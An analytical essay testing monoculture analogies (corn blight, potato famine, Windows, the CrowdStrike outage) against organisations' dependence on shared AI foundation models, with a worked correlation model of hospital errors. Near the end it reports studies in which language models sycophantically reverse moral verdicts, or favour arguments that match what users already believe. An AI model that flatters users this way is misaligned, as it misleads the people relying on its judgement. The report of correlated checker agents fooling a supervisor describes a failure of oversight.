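# Where crop and software monoculture analogies mislead about dependence on AI foundation models

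## The monoculture argument and how to test it

A monoculture is a population whose members are mostly alike in some respect that matters for failure. The word comes from farming, where it means growing one crop over a large area. The usual worry there is that a disease able to kill one plant can kill them all. Writers on computer security borrowed the word for networks in which nearly every machine runs the same operating system. Critics of artificial intelligence now apply it to hospitals, employers and governments that rely on the same few AI models. The opposite is a polyculture, in which the varieties, programs or models differ from one member or decision-maker to the next.

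The monoculture argument reasons by analogy from cases people know well (crops or software) to one they know less well (AI models). In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against drawing conclusions from "a quick analogy with agriculture". They examine the main objections to shared algorithms in hiring and find most of them weaker than the critics suppose. Raghavan had earlier co-written *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which was the first paper to express the worry mathematically.

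### What organisations depend on

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people use or adapt for many tasks. Familiar examples are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Developers also make new models out of old ones. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour; a hospital group might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, often so that a small, cheap model imitates a large one. Either way, the new model has its own name and weights but may still have some of the old model's faults. A count of model names can therefore overstate how many separate models an industry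 relies on.

Organisations depend on foundation models in different ways, with different risks. Many send each request over the internet to a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers. The supplier can improve, damage or withdraw that model for every customer at once. Others download a model's weights and run their own copy. The supplier cannot switch that copy off or fix it, so each operator has to install any corrected version itself. Some buy a product with a model inside it, such as a tool that writes up doctors' notes. The vendor chooses the model, the buyer may not know which one it is, and competing products may send their requests to the same hosted model.

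In June 2026, Anthropic took its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a United States government directive against their use by foreign nationals, according to *Canada's Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Carney, Canada's prime minister, blamed overreliance on certain models. He compared the situation to the 2008 financial crisis and called for "redundancy and diversity", according to *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance* (Dayanc, 2026). But users lost access because of a government order, not because a fault in the models had spread from user to user. A second hosted model from another American company could have faced the same kind of order, while an organisation running its own copy of a model would have kept working. Depending on the same model can therefore expose users to several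 different risks, and only some of them resemble disease spreading through a crop.

### The argument in five links

In the United Nations University's *The Invisible Handshake* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala draws on ecology to argue that the uniformity that makes a monoculture productive also lets a single flaw spread quickly through the whole system. His example is a person who pastes one chatbot's answer into another for a second opinion. Because the two models are built on similar data and assumptions, the second tends to build on the first answer, and the user mistakes this for independent confirmation.

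*Scaling Sameness*, by the Australian research body Gradient Institute, describes a related danger for organisations that have AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) check one another's work. If the agents run on the same model, or on models with similar training, one unusual input can make them all fail. The supervisor then sees all the agents agree, as they would if the work were correct.

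In *AI in Government*, the blogger prue (2025) extends the argument to governments. The leading models have similar designs, train on overlapping internet data and are tuned in similar ways, so several may share the same flaw. In prue's scenario, several governments' models all misread minor military drills as preparation for war and advise countermeasures at the same time, and officials who have come to trust the advice do not question it. The blogger concedes that the scenario is somewhat absurd and proposes a portfolio of different models as the remedy.

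*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) refers to the idea behind these examples as the "component sharing hypothesis". The hypothesis is that systemic exclusion, where the same people are refused everywhere, gets worse when different organisations adopt the same foundation model or models trained on the same data.

All these versions run together several claims that can be true or false separately. Spelled out, the argument has five links:

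1. The members share a weakness.
2. Something finds it. This may be a disease, an attacker, a faulty update or an ordinary input that happens to trigger the error.
3. It reaches all of them, or enough of them to matter.
4. Repair comes too late to prevent serious harm.
5. Variety would have prevented the loss, because members of a different kind would have kept working.

The first four links describe how a loss occurs. The fifth, on which the case for diversifying rests, is that variety would have prevented it. Since each link depends on the ones before it, modest doubts add up. If, for illustration, each link had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance of a loss would be about 41% (0.8 to the fourth power), and the chance of a loss that variety would have prevented would be about 33%. Breaking the chain would still leave other routes to harm open, as the Anthropic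 episode shows.

The computer outage of July 2024 illustrates each step of the monoculture argument. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty routine update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and emergency phone lines went down in several American states. The magazine Prospect blamed monoculture and drew a parallel with Irish potatoes and American maize. The affected machines all ran the same security program, which had access to the most sensitive parts of the system. The company's own update, rather than an attack, caused the failure and carried it to customers. Repair was slow because a fault that deep in the system can leave a machine unable to restart. Prospect recommended making critical systems redundant and independent of one another.

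In the AI version of the argument, the more widely a weakness is shared, the less a second supplier helps, and proponents seldom say so. In prue's scenario, the governments could have bought from different laboratories and still received the same bad advice. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) reports that researchers at Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen say the same of companies. Those using several AI providers may still suffer simultaneous failures, because the providers share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions. If that is right, there is more reason to worry about monoculture, but the usual remedy of using several suppliers is less effective. Gradient Institute accepts this, and recommends human review and rule-based checks alongside models with a different training history.

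### How to judge an argument from analogy

The philosopher Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), set out arguments from analogy as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Each row records a likeness between the two, and each column shows the connections within a single case, above all what causes what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates the layout with Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets. Mars, like Earth, orbits the sun, turns on its axis and has a moon (Mars has two), so it may support life. The rows match well, but Reid's list does not show how any of these features is connected to life on Earth.

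Hesse set three requirements for an argument by analogy. The two cases must have observable similarities. The connections in the source case must be causal, with no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. Finally, no one can have shown that the target lacks a property essential to the source. For example, physicists once reasoned about heat by analogy with a flowing fluid. On Hesse's view, that analogy failed when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

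Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) keeps the emphasis on causes but relaxes the other requirements. Bartha asks for a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the outcome, and some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target. Kenny Easwaran's review of the book sets out the resulting test. Features that are part of the connection are critical, and others are secondary. The conclusion is plausible if the two cases share at least one critical feature and are not known to differ in any critical feature. Secondary similarities and differences only make the analogy somewhat stronger or weaker.

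As a working rule, a similarity or difference matters to the monoculture analogy only if it involves something that helped cause the outcome in the original case. Potatoes are alive and AI models are not, but that matters only if being alive helped cause the crop loss. It did in one respect, because a crop disease multiplies on each plant it infects and then spreads to the next. An argument from potatoes to models therefore has to identify something that plays the same causal role for models.

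Counting similarities can mislead even careful people. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is cold, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold hinders life, so the earlier Mars is more likely to have supported it. Counting similarities can mislead in the same way about the 2024 outage. Prospect stresses that about 73% of desktop computers run Windows, but the 8.5 million that crashed were, as the magazine itself says, a tiny fraction of the world's computers. Windows machines without CrowdStrike's program did not receive the faulty update, so the damage depended on machines sharing that program as well as an operating system.

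Philosophers have objected to both accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Hesse's causal requirement is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning because lightning shares twelve other properties with laboratory electricity, though he knew of no cause linking those properties to attraction by points. This objection does little for the monoculture argument, because its proponents do claim to know why the crops and computers failed. John Norton denies that any general rule can validate analogies and holds that each one depends on local facts about the target. His view is a good reason to examine the links one at a time. Easwaran worried that Bartha's test is easy to pass, since one critical similarity is enough if no critical difference is known. Passing the test makes a conclusion worth investigating but does not confirm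 it.

Hesse's table, with the causal chain running down each column, looks like this for the monoculture argument:

| Link | Crop disease | Outage of July 2024 | What must hold for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weakness | Plants of one variety lack resistance to the same disease | The machines run the same security program | Models in different organisations go wrong on the same inputs |
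| Something finds it | A disease able to infect that variety appears | The supplier issues a faulty update | An attack, an update or an ordinary input triggers the error |
| It reaches all | The disease multiplies and moves from plant to plant | The update goes out to customers | The trigger arrives at many organisations within a short time |
| Repair comes too late | Growers cannot replace the crop that season | Crashed machines may be unable to restart | The errors do harm before anyone notices and corrects them |
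| Variety would have helped | A resistant variety survives | Machines without the program keep running | A different model gets the case right, and someone acts on its answer |

Crop and software monocultures differ in how problems spread and who can fix them, so the support that each analogy provides for the monoculture argument can't simply be added together.

### One hundred hospitals

An example with invented figures illustrates the difference between shared and separate weaknesses. Suppose that 100 hospitals each use an AI model to advise on cases, and that each model gets 5% of case types wrong. If a randomly chosen type of case reaches all 100 hospitals, how many get it wrong? Good real figures are hard to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls evidence particularly sparse on the risks that arise when AI systems interact with systems such as health care and finance.

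The expected number of hospitals in error is 100 × 0.05 = 5, whether they all use the same model or each uses a different one, because averages add up the same way even when errors are connected. Sharing a model changes the spread around that average.

If the errors are independent, between 1 and 9 hospitals err on about 97% of case types, and the chance that 20 or more err on a given case type is about one in ten million. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is about 2.2 hospitals. If all the hospitals use one model that gives the same answer everywhere, all 100 err on one case type in 20 and none err on the rest, so the standard deviation is about 21.8 hospitals.

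A formula covers both situations and everything in between. Write *n* for the number of hospitals, *p* for the share of case types that each gets wrong, and *r* for the correlation between the errors of any two hospitals: 0 if the errors are independent, 1 if the hospitals always err together. Score each hospital 1 if it errs and 0 if it does not. One hospital's score has variance *p*(1−*p*), variance being the square of the standard deviation. The variance of the total is the sum of the *n* separate variances plus a covariance term for every ordered pair of hospitals. There are *n*(*n*−1) such pairs, and each contributes *r* × *p*(1−*p*). Collecting terms gives

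variance = *np*(1−*p*)(1 + (*n*−1)*r*)

With 100 hospitals and a 5% error rate, *np*(1−*p*) is 4.75, and the results are:

| Correlation *r* | Standard deviation (hospitals) | Average of the squared number in error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 3.1 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 265 |
| 1 | 21.8 | 500 |

Even a weak correlation widens the spread considerably, because the formula multiplies it by 99. At *r* = 0.1, where the models disagree about most of their errors, the spread is already more than three times what independence would give. Adding hospitals does not remove the effect. With 1,000 hospitals, the standard deviation falls to about 0.7% of the hospitals if errors are independent, but stays near 7% at *r* = 0.1.

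Whether the wider spread is bad depends on how harm grows with the number of hospitals in error. If each failing hospital does the same harm whatever the others do, the long-run total is identical in every row of the table. If harm grows faster than the number of failures, say because neighbouring hospitals can no longer take the misdiagnosed patients, correlation increases the total. If harm grows with the square of the number, one shared model does about 17 times as much harm as independent models (500 against 30). *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) uses this kind of cost for farms that take fertiliser advice from a common model. The model's errors can push many farms to over-apply or under-apply together, and the cost rises with the square of the overall imbalance. The ranking reverses if a single failing hospital is enough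 for disaster, because independent models produce at least one failure on 99.4% of case types, and a shared model on only 5%.

The formula assumes that every hospital has the same error rate and every pair of hospitals has the same correlation. It gives the spread but not the exact chance that all 100 fail. Hospitals that share one model need not have *r* = 1, because a single algorithm can behave non-deterministically, as Hedden and Raghavan point out. The example also assumes that the case reaches every hospital, and it leaves out how long correction takes.

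Those omissions have to be filled from evidence. The history of the corn blight, the potato famine and the 2003 report on Microsoft's dominance comes next because it shows what caused the losses on the crop and software side of all five links. The sections on what different AI models have in common and on measuring their mistakes then test the shared weakness, and the measurements give a value for *r*. The section on how pathogens and attackers find the weak point tests discovery and reach, and the one on whether a supplier can repair every user at once tests late repair. Harm from uniform decisions is treated separately because it needs none of these links. For example, Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two firms sharing a more accurate hiring algorithm can make worse hires overall even without a shock. The section on whether a second model lowers the risk covers the fifth link, variety,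 and its answer depends on the findings about the other four.

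## What the corn, potato and Windows cases show

Irish potatoes and American corn, the two crops that Prospect compared with the 2024 outage, failed for different reasons. American corn plants differed in many of their genes but shared one faulty component, which seed companies removed within two years. In Europe in 1845, probably no potato variety had strong resistance to the new disease, so growing more varieties might have made little difference. One of the people who first warned of a software monoculture in Windows later found three flaws in the argument.

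### Corn in 1970: different hybrids, one shared component

By 1970 almost all American corn grew from hybrid seed, which companies make by crossing two inbred lines. To keep the mother line from pollinating itself, companies paid crews to pull off its tassels, which carry the pollen. From the early 1960s many companies avoided that expense by using mother plants that shed no working pollen because they had Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a corn plant gets it from its mother. Other sources of male sterility existed, but Shike explains in *When the Corn Died* that this one did not break down in hot weather. Marvin Bauer of Purdue University estimated in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85 to 90% of the corn grown in 1970 contained Texas cytoplasm.

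Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, had done little damage in the United States before the epidemic. The strain that caused the epidemic, race T, has about 1.2 million letters of DNA that the older strain lacks, according to *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* (Condon, Leng and colleagues, 2013). The extra DNA includes the genes for a poison called T-toxin. The toxin acts on URF13, a protein that corn with Texas cytoplasm makes in its mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. The mitochondria then leak, and the cell dies. URF13 also makes the plants male-sterile, according to *Comparative genomics of host-specialized populations of Corynespora cassiicola*. Seed companies wanted Texas cytoplasm for this sterility, so they could not simply remove the protein that made the corn vulnerable.

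The cleanest test of the cytoplasm came from a different disease. In 1967 a seed grower in Wisconsin noticed unfamiliar symptoms on his corn, caused by another fungus. The plant pathologist Gayle Worf recalls the investigation in the University of Wisconsin's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025). In the seed fields, the fungus badly blighted the mother plants but left the male plants beside them almost untouched. Worf and his colleague Deane Arny then planted inbred lines that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm. Only the lines with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible. *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery* (Condon, Elliott and colleagues, 2018) calls it a coincidence that this fungus arrived at about the same time as race T. Each fungus makes its own toxin, but both toxins harm plants with the same component.

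Farmers planted more than one variety of corn. In the spring of 1970 Art Hooker, a scientist at the University of Illinois, wrote that breeders used many inbred lines, which gave American hybrids some genetic variety, but that the cytoplasm of the crop was "essentially uniform". The variety in the genes of the cell nucleus was also limited. Donald Duvick, a breeder at the seed company Pioneer, notes in *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* that six inbred lines went into the hybrids on 71% of the hybrid corn area that year.

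Still, the cytoplasm made the difference in the field. Pioneer had a new hybrid that it had not yet put into Texas cytoplasm, and Terry Williams, a young scientist at the company, gave his father enough seed for 15 acres in Indiana. Williams told Shike that the field stood out so clearly that farmers drove in to find out what his father had done differently. Most of those farmers could have switched brands and still planted seed with the same cytoplasm. The Canadian activist Pat Mooney complained in 1979 that brand names had disguised the uniformity of the seed, as Curry (2022) recounts in *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography*. Similarly, a buyer comparing AI products may not be able to tell from the brand names that they run on the same model.

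### How much of the crop the blight destroyed

Race T spread through Florida and the other southeastern states from late February 1970. Wind carried the spores north, and by late August the disease had reached Minnesota and Ontario. Bauer estimated that production fell about 700 million bushels, or roughly 15%, short of the 4.8 billion forecast. Some fields lost nearly their whole crop.

Close to nine-tenths of the crop had the weakness, and the country lost about 15% of its corn. Bauer names three conditions for such an epidemic: a susceptible plant, a virulent pathogen and weather that suits the pathogen. He argues that the blight would not have spread widely if any one of them had been missing. Drought held the disease back in the western Corn Belt, although it also did damage of its own. Of the five links, the first (a shared weakness) held for nearly the whole crop, while the third (reaching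 all the members) held only in part. The share of plants with the weakness set an upper limit on the damage from the blight, and the weather helped determine how much damage occurred.

Even the 15% is uncertain, because it measures the shortfall from a forecast and includes some drought damage. Pataky (2020), a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, reports that average yield fell 16% from the previous year, largely because of the blight. According to Shike's article, the disease ravaged an estimated 25% of the crop, but this may be the share affected rather than the share lost. *Blight is right*, a post on the blog agro.biodiver.se, responds to a reader who had once shown colleagues about 70 years of American corn yields without dates and asked them to find the blight year, which none of them could do. The blogger tried it and agreed that 1970 does not look extraordinary against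 the rising trend. The dip is easier to see with the trend removed, but the drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993 did more harm.

The blogger still blames genetic uniformity for the dip, and the biology supports that. But the corn blight does not prove that monoculture ends in catastrophe. Almost every plant had the same flaw, yet the national loss was smaller than the loss from a bad drought.

### Why the epidemic lasted one season

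For the 1971 planting, the industry had enough resistant or partly resistant seed for about half the crop, but Bauer gives the weather more credit than the seed for ending the epidemic. He drew on the Corn Blight Watch Experiment, which sent observers to fields across the Corn Belt every two weeks. The fungus had survived the winter in the Corn Belt and was present earlier than in 1970. However, a warm, dry spring let farmers plant 10 days to two weeks earlier than usual, and much of the crop was nearly mature before the infection became serious. Cool, dry weather from mid-July to mid-August then slowed the disease. In late August, about 55% of the acreage had slight or mild infection, and only about 5% had severe infection. The 1971 yields were the highest recorded up to then.

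Growers helped themselves by planting 5 to 20% more resistant seed than expected outside the Deep South, with more of it going to the places the blight had hit hardest. But Bauer thought the disease would have done more damage in 1971 if the weather had been warmer and wetter. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, dates the epidemic to 1970–1971, which has some support because mild infection was widespread in the second year. The epidemic is usually dated to a single year, which fits the losses better than the spread of the fungus.

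By 1972 companies had made the lasting repair by going back to ordinary cytoplasm and to pulling tassels, which they could do after one cycle of seed production. Average yield that year was 10% higher than in any earlier year, according to Pataky. The repair was quick partly because the experiments that found the cause also pointed to the remedy, and partly because breeders could replace the one faulty component and keep the rest of their work. Finding an unknown resistance gene would have taken longer.

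Duvick points out that a crop can look uniform in the field while breeders hold many alternatives in reserve. In his 1981 survey of breeding programmes, American breeders reported 454 released corn hybrids and another 7,642 in advanced trials. Those figures describe 1980, after the industry had broadened its stock, and Duvick worked for a seed company that had an interest in the answer. But the distinction is useful, because variety in reserve shortens a failure even though it doesn't prevent the first season's loss.

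During the switch, some farmers in 1971 had to plant grain from their own bins or second-generation seed, which yields less than a fresh hybrid. New resistant hybrids reached farms without the usual long testing. Corn also remained vulnerable wherever the cytoplasm was still in use. In 1974 an outbreak in South Africa led breeders there to withdraw it too, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management*.

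### Mistake or bad luck

Textbooks have often described the epidemic as a catastrophic mistake by breeders who ignored the danger of uniformity. In *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024) disagree. They call it an unusual and unlucky consequence of an advance meant to make seed production more efficient, and present the recovery as a model of careful public research. Pataky had told Shike, some 40 years after the blight, that it taught the industry that "without diversity, we are vulnerable". The two views are compatible, since a decision can be reasonable when made and still leave a crop vulnerable.

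The disagreement is mostly about what the seed companies could have known. According to Bauer, nobody knew of the susceptibility when companies first put Texas cytoplasm into their hybrids. *Genetic Diversity, Conservation, and Utilization of Plant Genetic Resources*, a review of crop diversity, cites the episode as an example of introducing plants without proper screening. But the review also reports that the hybrids resisted most of the common corn diseases, so ordinary screening would probably have passed them. Only a test against race T, or a fungus like it, would have revealed the susceptibility.

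Warnings about Texas cytoplasm began before 1970. Bruns dates the discovery of the new race to 1961, in the Philippines. In the autumn of 1968, Worf presented his results to a meeting of seed producers and suggested that they return to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites. The chief distributor of inbred seed berated him. Hooker saw symptoms of the leaf blight in the fall of 1969, when the seed for 1970 was already in storage. On this record, the original choice of Texas cytoplasm looks defensible. Keeping it in most of the crop after 1968 is harder to defend, even though Worf's evidence concerned a different disease.

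Bruns draws the traditional lesson, warning the seed trade never again to narrow a crop's genetics so far. Condon, Leng and colleagues also describe the popularity of Texas cytoplasm as disastrous, because it gave the fungus a monoculture of susceptible plants. Balint-Kurti and Pataky accept the same cause, attributing the epidemic to the prevalence of the cytoplasm together with a new race of the fungus. Their revision concerns blame and how often such epidemics should be expected, and it leaves the explanation of how this one happened unchanged.

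If the corn blight was a freak event, we can learn little from it about the risk to other uniform systems. An earlier case suggests that it was not quite a freak event. In the 1940s a related fungus destroyed oats in 20 American states, as Condon, Leng and colleagues recount. Breeders had recently given those oats a gene that protected them from another disease, crown rust, and the fungus made a toxin that worked only on plants with that gene. So within about 30 years, two American grain crops suffered epidemics through a trait that breeders had spread on purpose. But two cases do not give a rate, because a fair estimate would also have to count the uniform crops that had no epidemic, and few histories cover those.

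The story of the blight also spread through political argument. Curry, a historian of science, describes how critics of agribusiness in the 1970s and 1980s used it to argue against corporate control of seed. Some observers praised the fast public response, but the sociologist Jack Kloppenburg replied that public research had endangered the harvest by becoming subordinate to private companies. Control of a supply can matter as much as disease, but the toxin acted on Texas cytoplasm regardless of who owned the seed.

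### Potatoes in 1845: would other varieties have survived?

In the best-known version of the potato story, the Irish planted a single variety whose plants were genetically identical, and a disease killed them all. The security expert Bruce Schneier tells this version in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, his 2010 essay on computer security, and contrasts Ireland with South America, where farmers grew many kinds of potato. This version combines the claim that the Irish planted one variety with the claim that other potatoes would have survived. The second claim matters more for the analogy, but it is much less certain.

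*Phytophthora infestans*, the fungus-like organism that causes potato late blight, reached Europe in 1845. People first noticed the disease in Belgium at the end of June, and over the summer it spread across the continent to Britain and Ireland. To identify the strain, Yoshida, Schuenemann and colleagues extracted DNA from infected leaves that collectors dried in the 19th century (*The rise and fall of the Phytophthora infestans lineage*, 2013). They compared 11 of these samples, from Ireland, Britain, mainland Europe and North America, with 15 modern strains. The old samples all belonged to a single genetic type, which they named HERB-1. It lasted for at least 50 years and was distinct from every modern strain they examined.

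A second team, Martin and colleagues, studied other old samples and proposed that several lineages had spread across Europe. *Mining Herbaria for Plant Pathogen Genomes* (Yoshida, Burbano and colleagues, 2014) then compared genomes from both projects on the same scale. The genetic distances between the 19th-century samples were 0.008 to 0.013. Two members of a single modern lineage, US-1, differed by 0.024, and the old samples differed from that lineage by at least 0.05. The old samples were therefore as close to one another as members of one lineage would be, which fits a single strain.

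That strain was probably not unusually virulent. The 2014 paper attributes the severity of the epidemic to the extreme susceptibility of the potatoes that people grew at the time, with the Irish Lumper as its example. The argument rests on genes. A plant can defend itself if it recognises certain proteins that the pathogen uses during infection, and some resistance genes give it that ability. HERB-1 has versions of these proteins that four well-known resistance genes, and most of the others in modern potatoes, would recognise. It would probably fail to infect most varieties on sale today. (Pathogens can evolve ways around such genes, which is a matter for a later section.)

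Breeders began bringing those four genes into potatoes from a wild Mexican species in the early 20th century, so no European farmer in 1845 could have chosen a variety that had them. One strain also spread through Belgium, Germany, Britain and Ireland in a few years, and presumably the growers in those places did not all plant Lumpers. Some of the infected leaves in the 2013 study even came from tomato plants. This suggests that a mixed planting of the varieties then available in Europe would have offered little protection.

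Nobody has directly measured how much better other European varieties of the 1840s would have done than the Lumper. The old collections hold diseased leaves, so researchers can't use them to tell which plants stayed healthy. Although the 1840s varieties lacked the later resistance genes, some may have had weaker, partial resistance, which might have slowed the disease and saved part of a harvest. A direct test would mean infecting those varieties with HERB-1, which researchers have not found among the modern samples they have examined. There is good evidence that strong resistance of the modern kind was unavailable in Europe. It is plausible but untested that no variety would have done noticeably better than the Lumper.

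Schneier's contrast with South America is weaker than he suggests. He describes potatoes there as adapted to local soil and climate, but that doesn't make them resistant to blight. The pathogen is widely accepted to have originated in Mexico's Toluca Valley, where it evolved alongside the wild relatives of the potato that it infects. Breeders found their resistance genes in one of those relatives. Having many varieties helps only if some of them can resist the disease, which is more likely if their ancestors lived with it.

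American chestnuts were genetically varied, but chestnut blight still destroyed nearly all of them because they shared a susceptibility to it. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) uses the example to distinguish vulnerability from uniformity, and notes that a uniform crop is not necessarily vulnerable. The council says cases like the chestnut are unusual, and that the problem is more often similar varieties relying on the same resistance gene. It also expects a mixture of crops and local varieties to reduce the damage from an epidemic.

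A mixture of crops would have mattered most in Ireland. The blight struck potatoes across much of Europe, but it was catastrophic in Ireland because people there relied on potatoes for food more than people elsewhere. About a million died and another million left. Political and economic circumstances made the famine worse. Some grain in the Irish diet would have helped whether or not a better potato existed. For an organisation that relies on AI models, the equivalent of grain is a way to do the work without a model, and a contract with a second AI supplier is closer to a second variety of potato.

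### The dispute over Windows

In 2003 a group of security experts, including Dan Geer and Bruce Schneier, published a paper calling software monocultures dangerous and Microsoft the most dangerous source of them. Geer defended this position in *Monoculture* (2003), an exchange with Dave Aucsmith in IEEE Security & Privacy. His main concern was cascade failure, in which an attack turns each victim into a new attacker. Such an attack spreads most easily when all the machines are alike, because the attacking program only has to find machines it has not yet hit. Geer argued that Windows was both nearly universal and full of security holes, and that its dominance drew nearly all the attacks. He concluded that "the only answer is platform diversity".

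In this version of the argument, the analogy with crop disease is close, because an infected machine helps infect others, as a blighted plant does. The CrowdStrike outage was a different kind of failure because it didn't have to spread from one machine to another.

Aucsmith replied that diversity costs enterprises money. They standardise on particular hardware and software because it is cheaper to buy, run and maintain, and many would have to develop separate versions of their own applications for each system. He added that an airline doesn't fly as many types of aircraft as possible just to reduce the chance that one design fault will ground its whole fleet. He also argued that living things vary in their defences but share basic machinery, such as the Krebs cycle, which helps cells obtain energy. Computers, he said, could likewise have varied defences, such as firewalls and antivirus programs,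 on top of standard interfaces.

The corn blight complicates that last comparison. T-toxin damaged the mitochondria, where the Krebs cycle runs, by acting through a protein found only in Texas cytoplasm. Ordinary corn has the same Krebs cycle but lacks that protein, so it was resistant. Aucsmith is right that a shared core can be safe, but a small change to it can be dangerous when copied across a crop for convenience.

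In 2010, Schneier still thought the analysis made sense as far as it went, but he found three flaws in it.

Schneier's first objection was that computers with the same software are not identical in the way the potatoes were. The particularly virulent Storm worm affected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most 1%. Other machines had up-to-date antivirus programs, sat inside locked-down networks or had different settings, and suppliers could issue patches quickly. Schneier does not say how much each of these contributed, and one worm is weak evidence. His objection still matters because the corn crop had less of this protection. Many corn hybrids shared the same cytoplasm when the fungus arrived, and growers could do little for the plants in mid-season. For AI models, the equivalent differences would be in the instructions, filters and human checks that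 each organisation puts around the model.

Schneier's second objection repeats Aucsmith's point about cost and adds one about safety. A company that runs half its computers on Windows and half on Linux needs more expertise and more money, though not twice as much. If it can't afford enough expertise, it may end up less secure. He thinks one system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert staff, so he puts protecting existing infrastructure ahead of diversifying it. Seed companies faced a smaller cost of this kind after 1970, when they had to hire crews to pull tassels again.

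His third objection is that two systems add very little variety. South American potato diversity comes from hundreds of varieties, and by that standard "two is little better than one". He also argues that a mixed network is less secure, because an attacker can enter through its weakest part.

As with the 100 hospitals, whether two operating systems are safer than one depends on what counts as failure. Suppose each of two systems has a 10% chance of a successful attack in a given year, independently of the other. If a company uses each on half its machines instead of one everywhere, its chance of losing every machine falls from 10% to 1%, but its chance of at least one break-in rises from 10% to 19%. Two systems are much better for a company that must keep some computers running at all times, but Schneier is right that they are worse for a company where a single break-in exposes all the customer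 records.

The crop cases are also evidence against using the number of varieties to measure protection from disease. Two kinds of cytoplasm would have protected much of the 1970 corn crop if farmers had planted the ordinary kind on a large share of the land. Planting a dozen European potato varieties in 1845 might have protected very little of the crop.

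## What AI models share when they are not copies of each other

The first step in the monoculture argument is that models in different organisations share a weakness, so they go wrong on the same inputs. In 1970, corn hybrids sold under different brand names shared one vulnerable component. AI models can have more in common than those hybrids did, or much less. At one extreme, every organisation uses the same hosted model. In between, organisations run copies of the same weights, fine-tuned versions of one base model, or models distilled from one teacher (the model whose outputs the new one learns from). At the other extreme, companies build their models separately but use overlapping data and similar training methods.

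The experiments only partly support the expectation that models share fewer weaknesses at each step down that list. Models built on the same base can fail on different questions, and models from rival companies can have the same flaw.

### One hosted model, or many copies of it

A fault in a hosted model, like one in web-based email, reaches every customer without having to spread. Crops have no close equivalent, because each farmer grows separate plants. Downloaded copies of a model are more like office computers running the same version of Windows, or like potatoes, which growers plant as tubers, so every plant of a variety is a genetic copy of the one before.

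The similarity weakens when the copies encounter a problem. A conventional program follows fixed instructions, so a faulty input usually produces the same failure on every machine with the same program and settings. CrowdStrike's faulty update, for example, crashed machines worldwide in the same way. There are exceptions, such as bugs that depend on timing.

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two hospitals using models with identical weights can therefore ask the same question and get different answers. An operator can reduce the randomness by always taking the most likely token, but the answer still depends on the rest of the input, including the operator's standing instructions,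 any attached documents and the earlier conversation.

A single sentence from the user can change a model's answer. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave models short first-person stories, including one about putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves ("wrong" or "acceptable"), added a reply from the user, and then asked for a second verdict. Hermes-3, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1, reversed the planted verdict on the peanut story with probability 0.12 after a neutral remark and 0.94 after the user stated the opposite opinion. These figures average over both planted verdicts, so the same weights would call the act wrong for one user and acceptable for another.

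The operator's instructions also affect how a model behaves. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported what the person was already inclined to do. Instructions to be more agreeable widened the gap to 59 points.

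A model's context partly determines whether a weakness causes errors, as weather did for vulnerable corn in the 1970 blight. A vulnerable plant could stay healthy in a dry field, and a model with a weakness can answer correctly when nothing in the input triggers it. But an operator can choose the instructions that form part of the context, while farmers had no control over the weather.

The hospital example can include this variation. Suppose all 100 hospitals run the same model, and that on a given case type each run errs with probability *q*, independently of the other runs. The covariance between two hospitals' errors is then the variance of *q* across case types, so

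*r* = variance of *q* / *p*(1−*p*)

where *p* is the average of *q*, still 5%. If the model always errs on 5% of case types and never on the rest, *r* is 1. If it errs 5% of the time on every case type, *r* is 0, and the hospitals fail as independently as if each had its own model. Between these extremes, suppose it errs half the time on 10% of case types and never on the others. Then *r* is about 0.47, and the standard deviation is about 15 hospitals. How closely identical copies fail together thus depends on how far their errors concentrate on particular inputs. The formula also assumes that the hospitals' prompts don't push the errors in a common direction. If every user has read the same false rumour and repeats it to the model, *q* rises for all of them at once.

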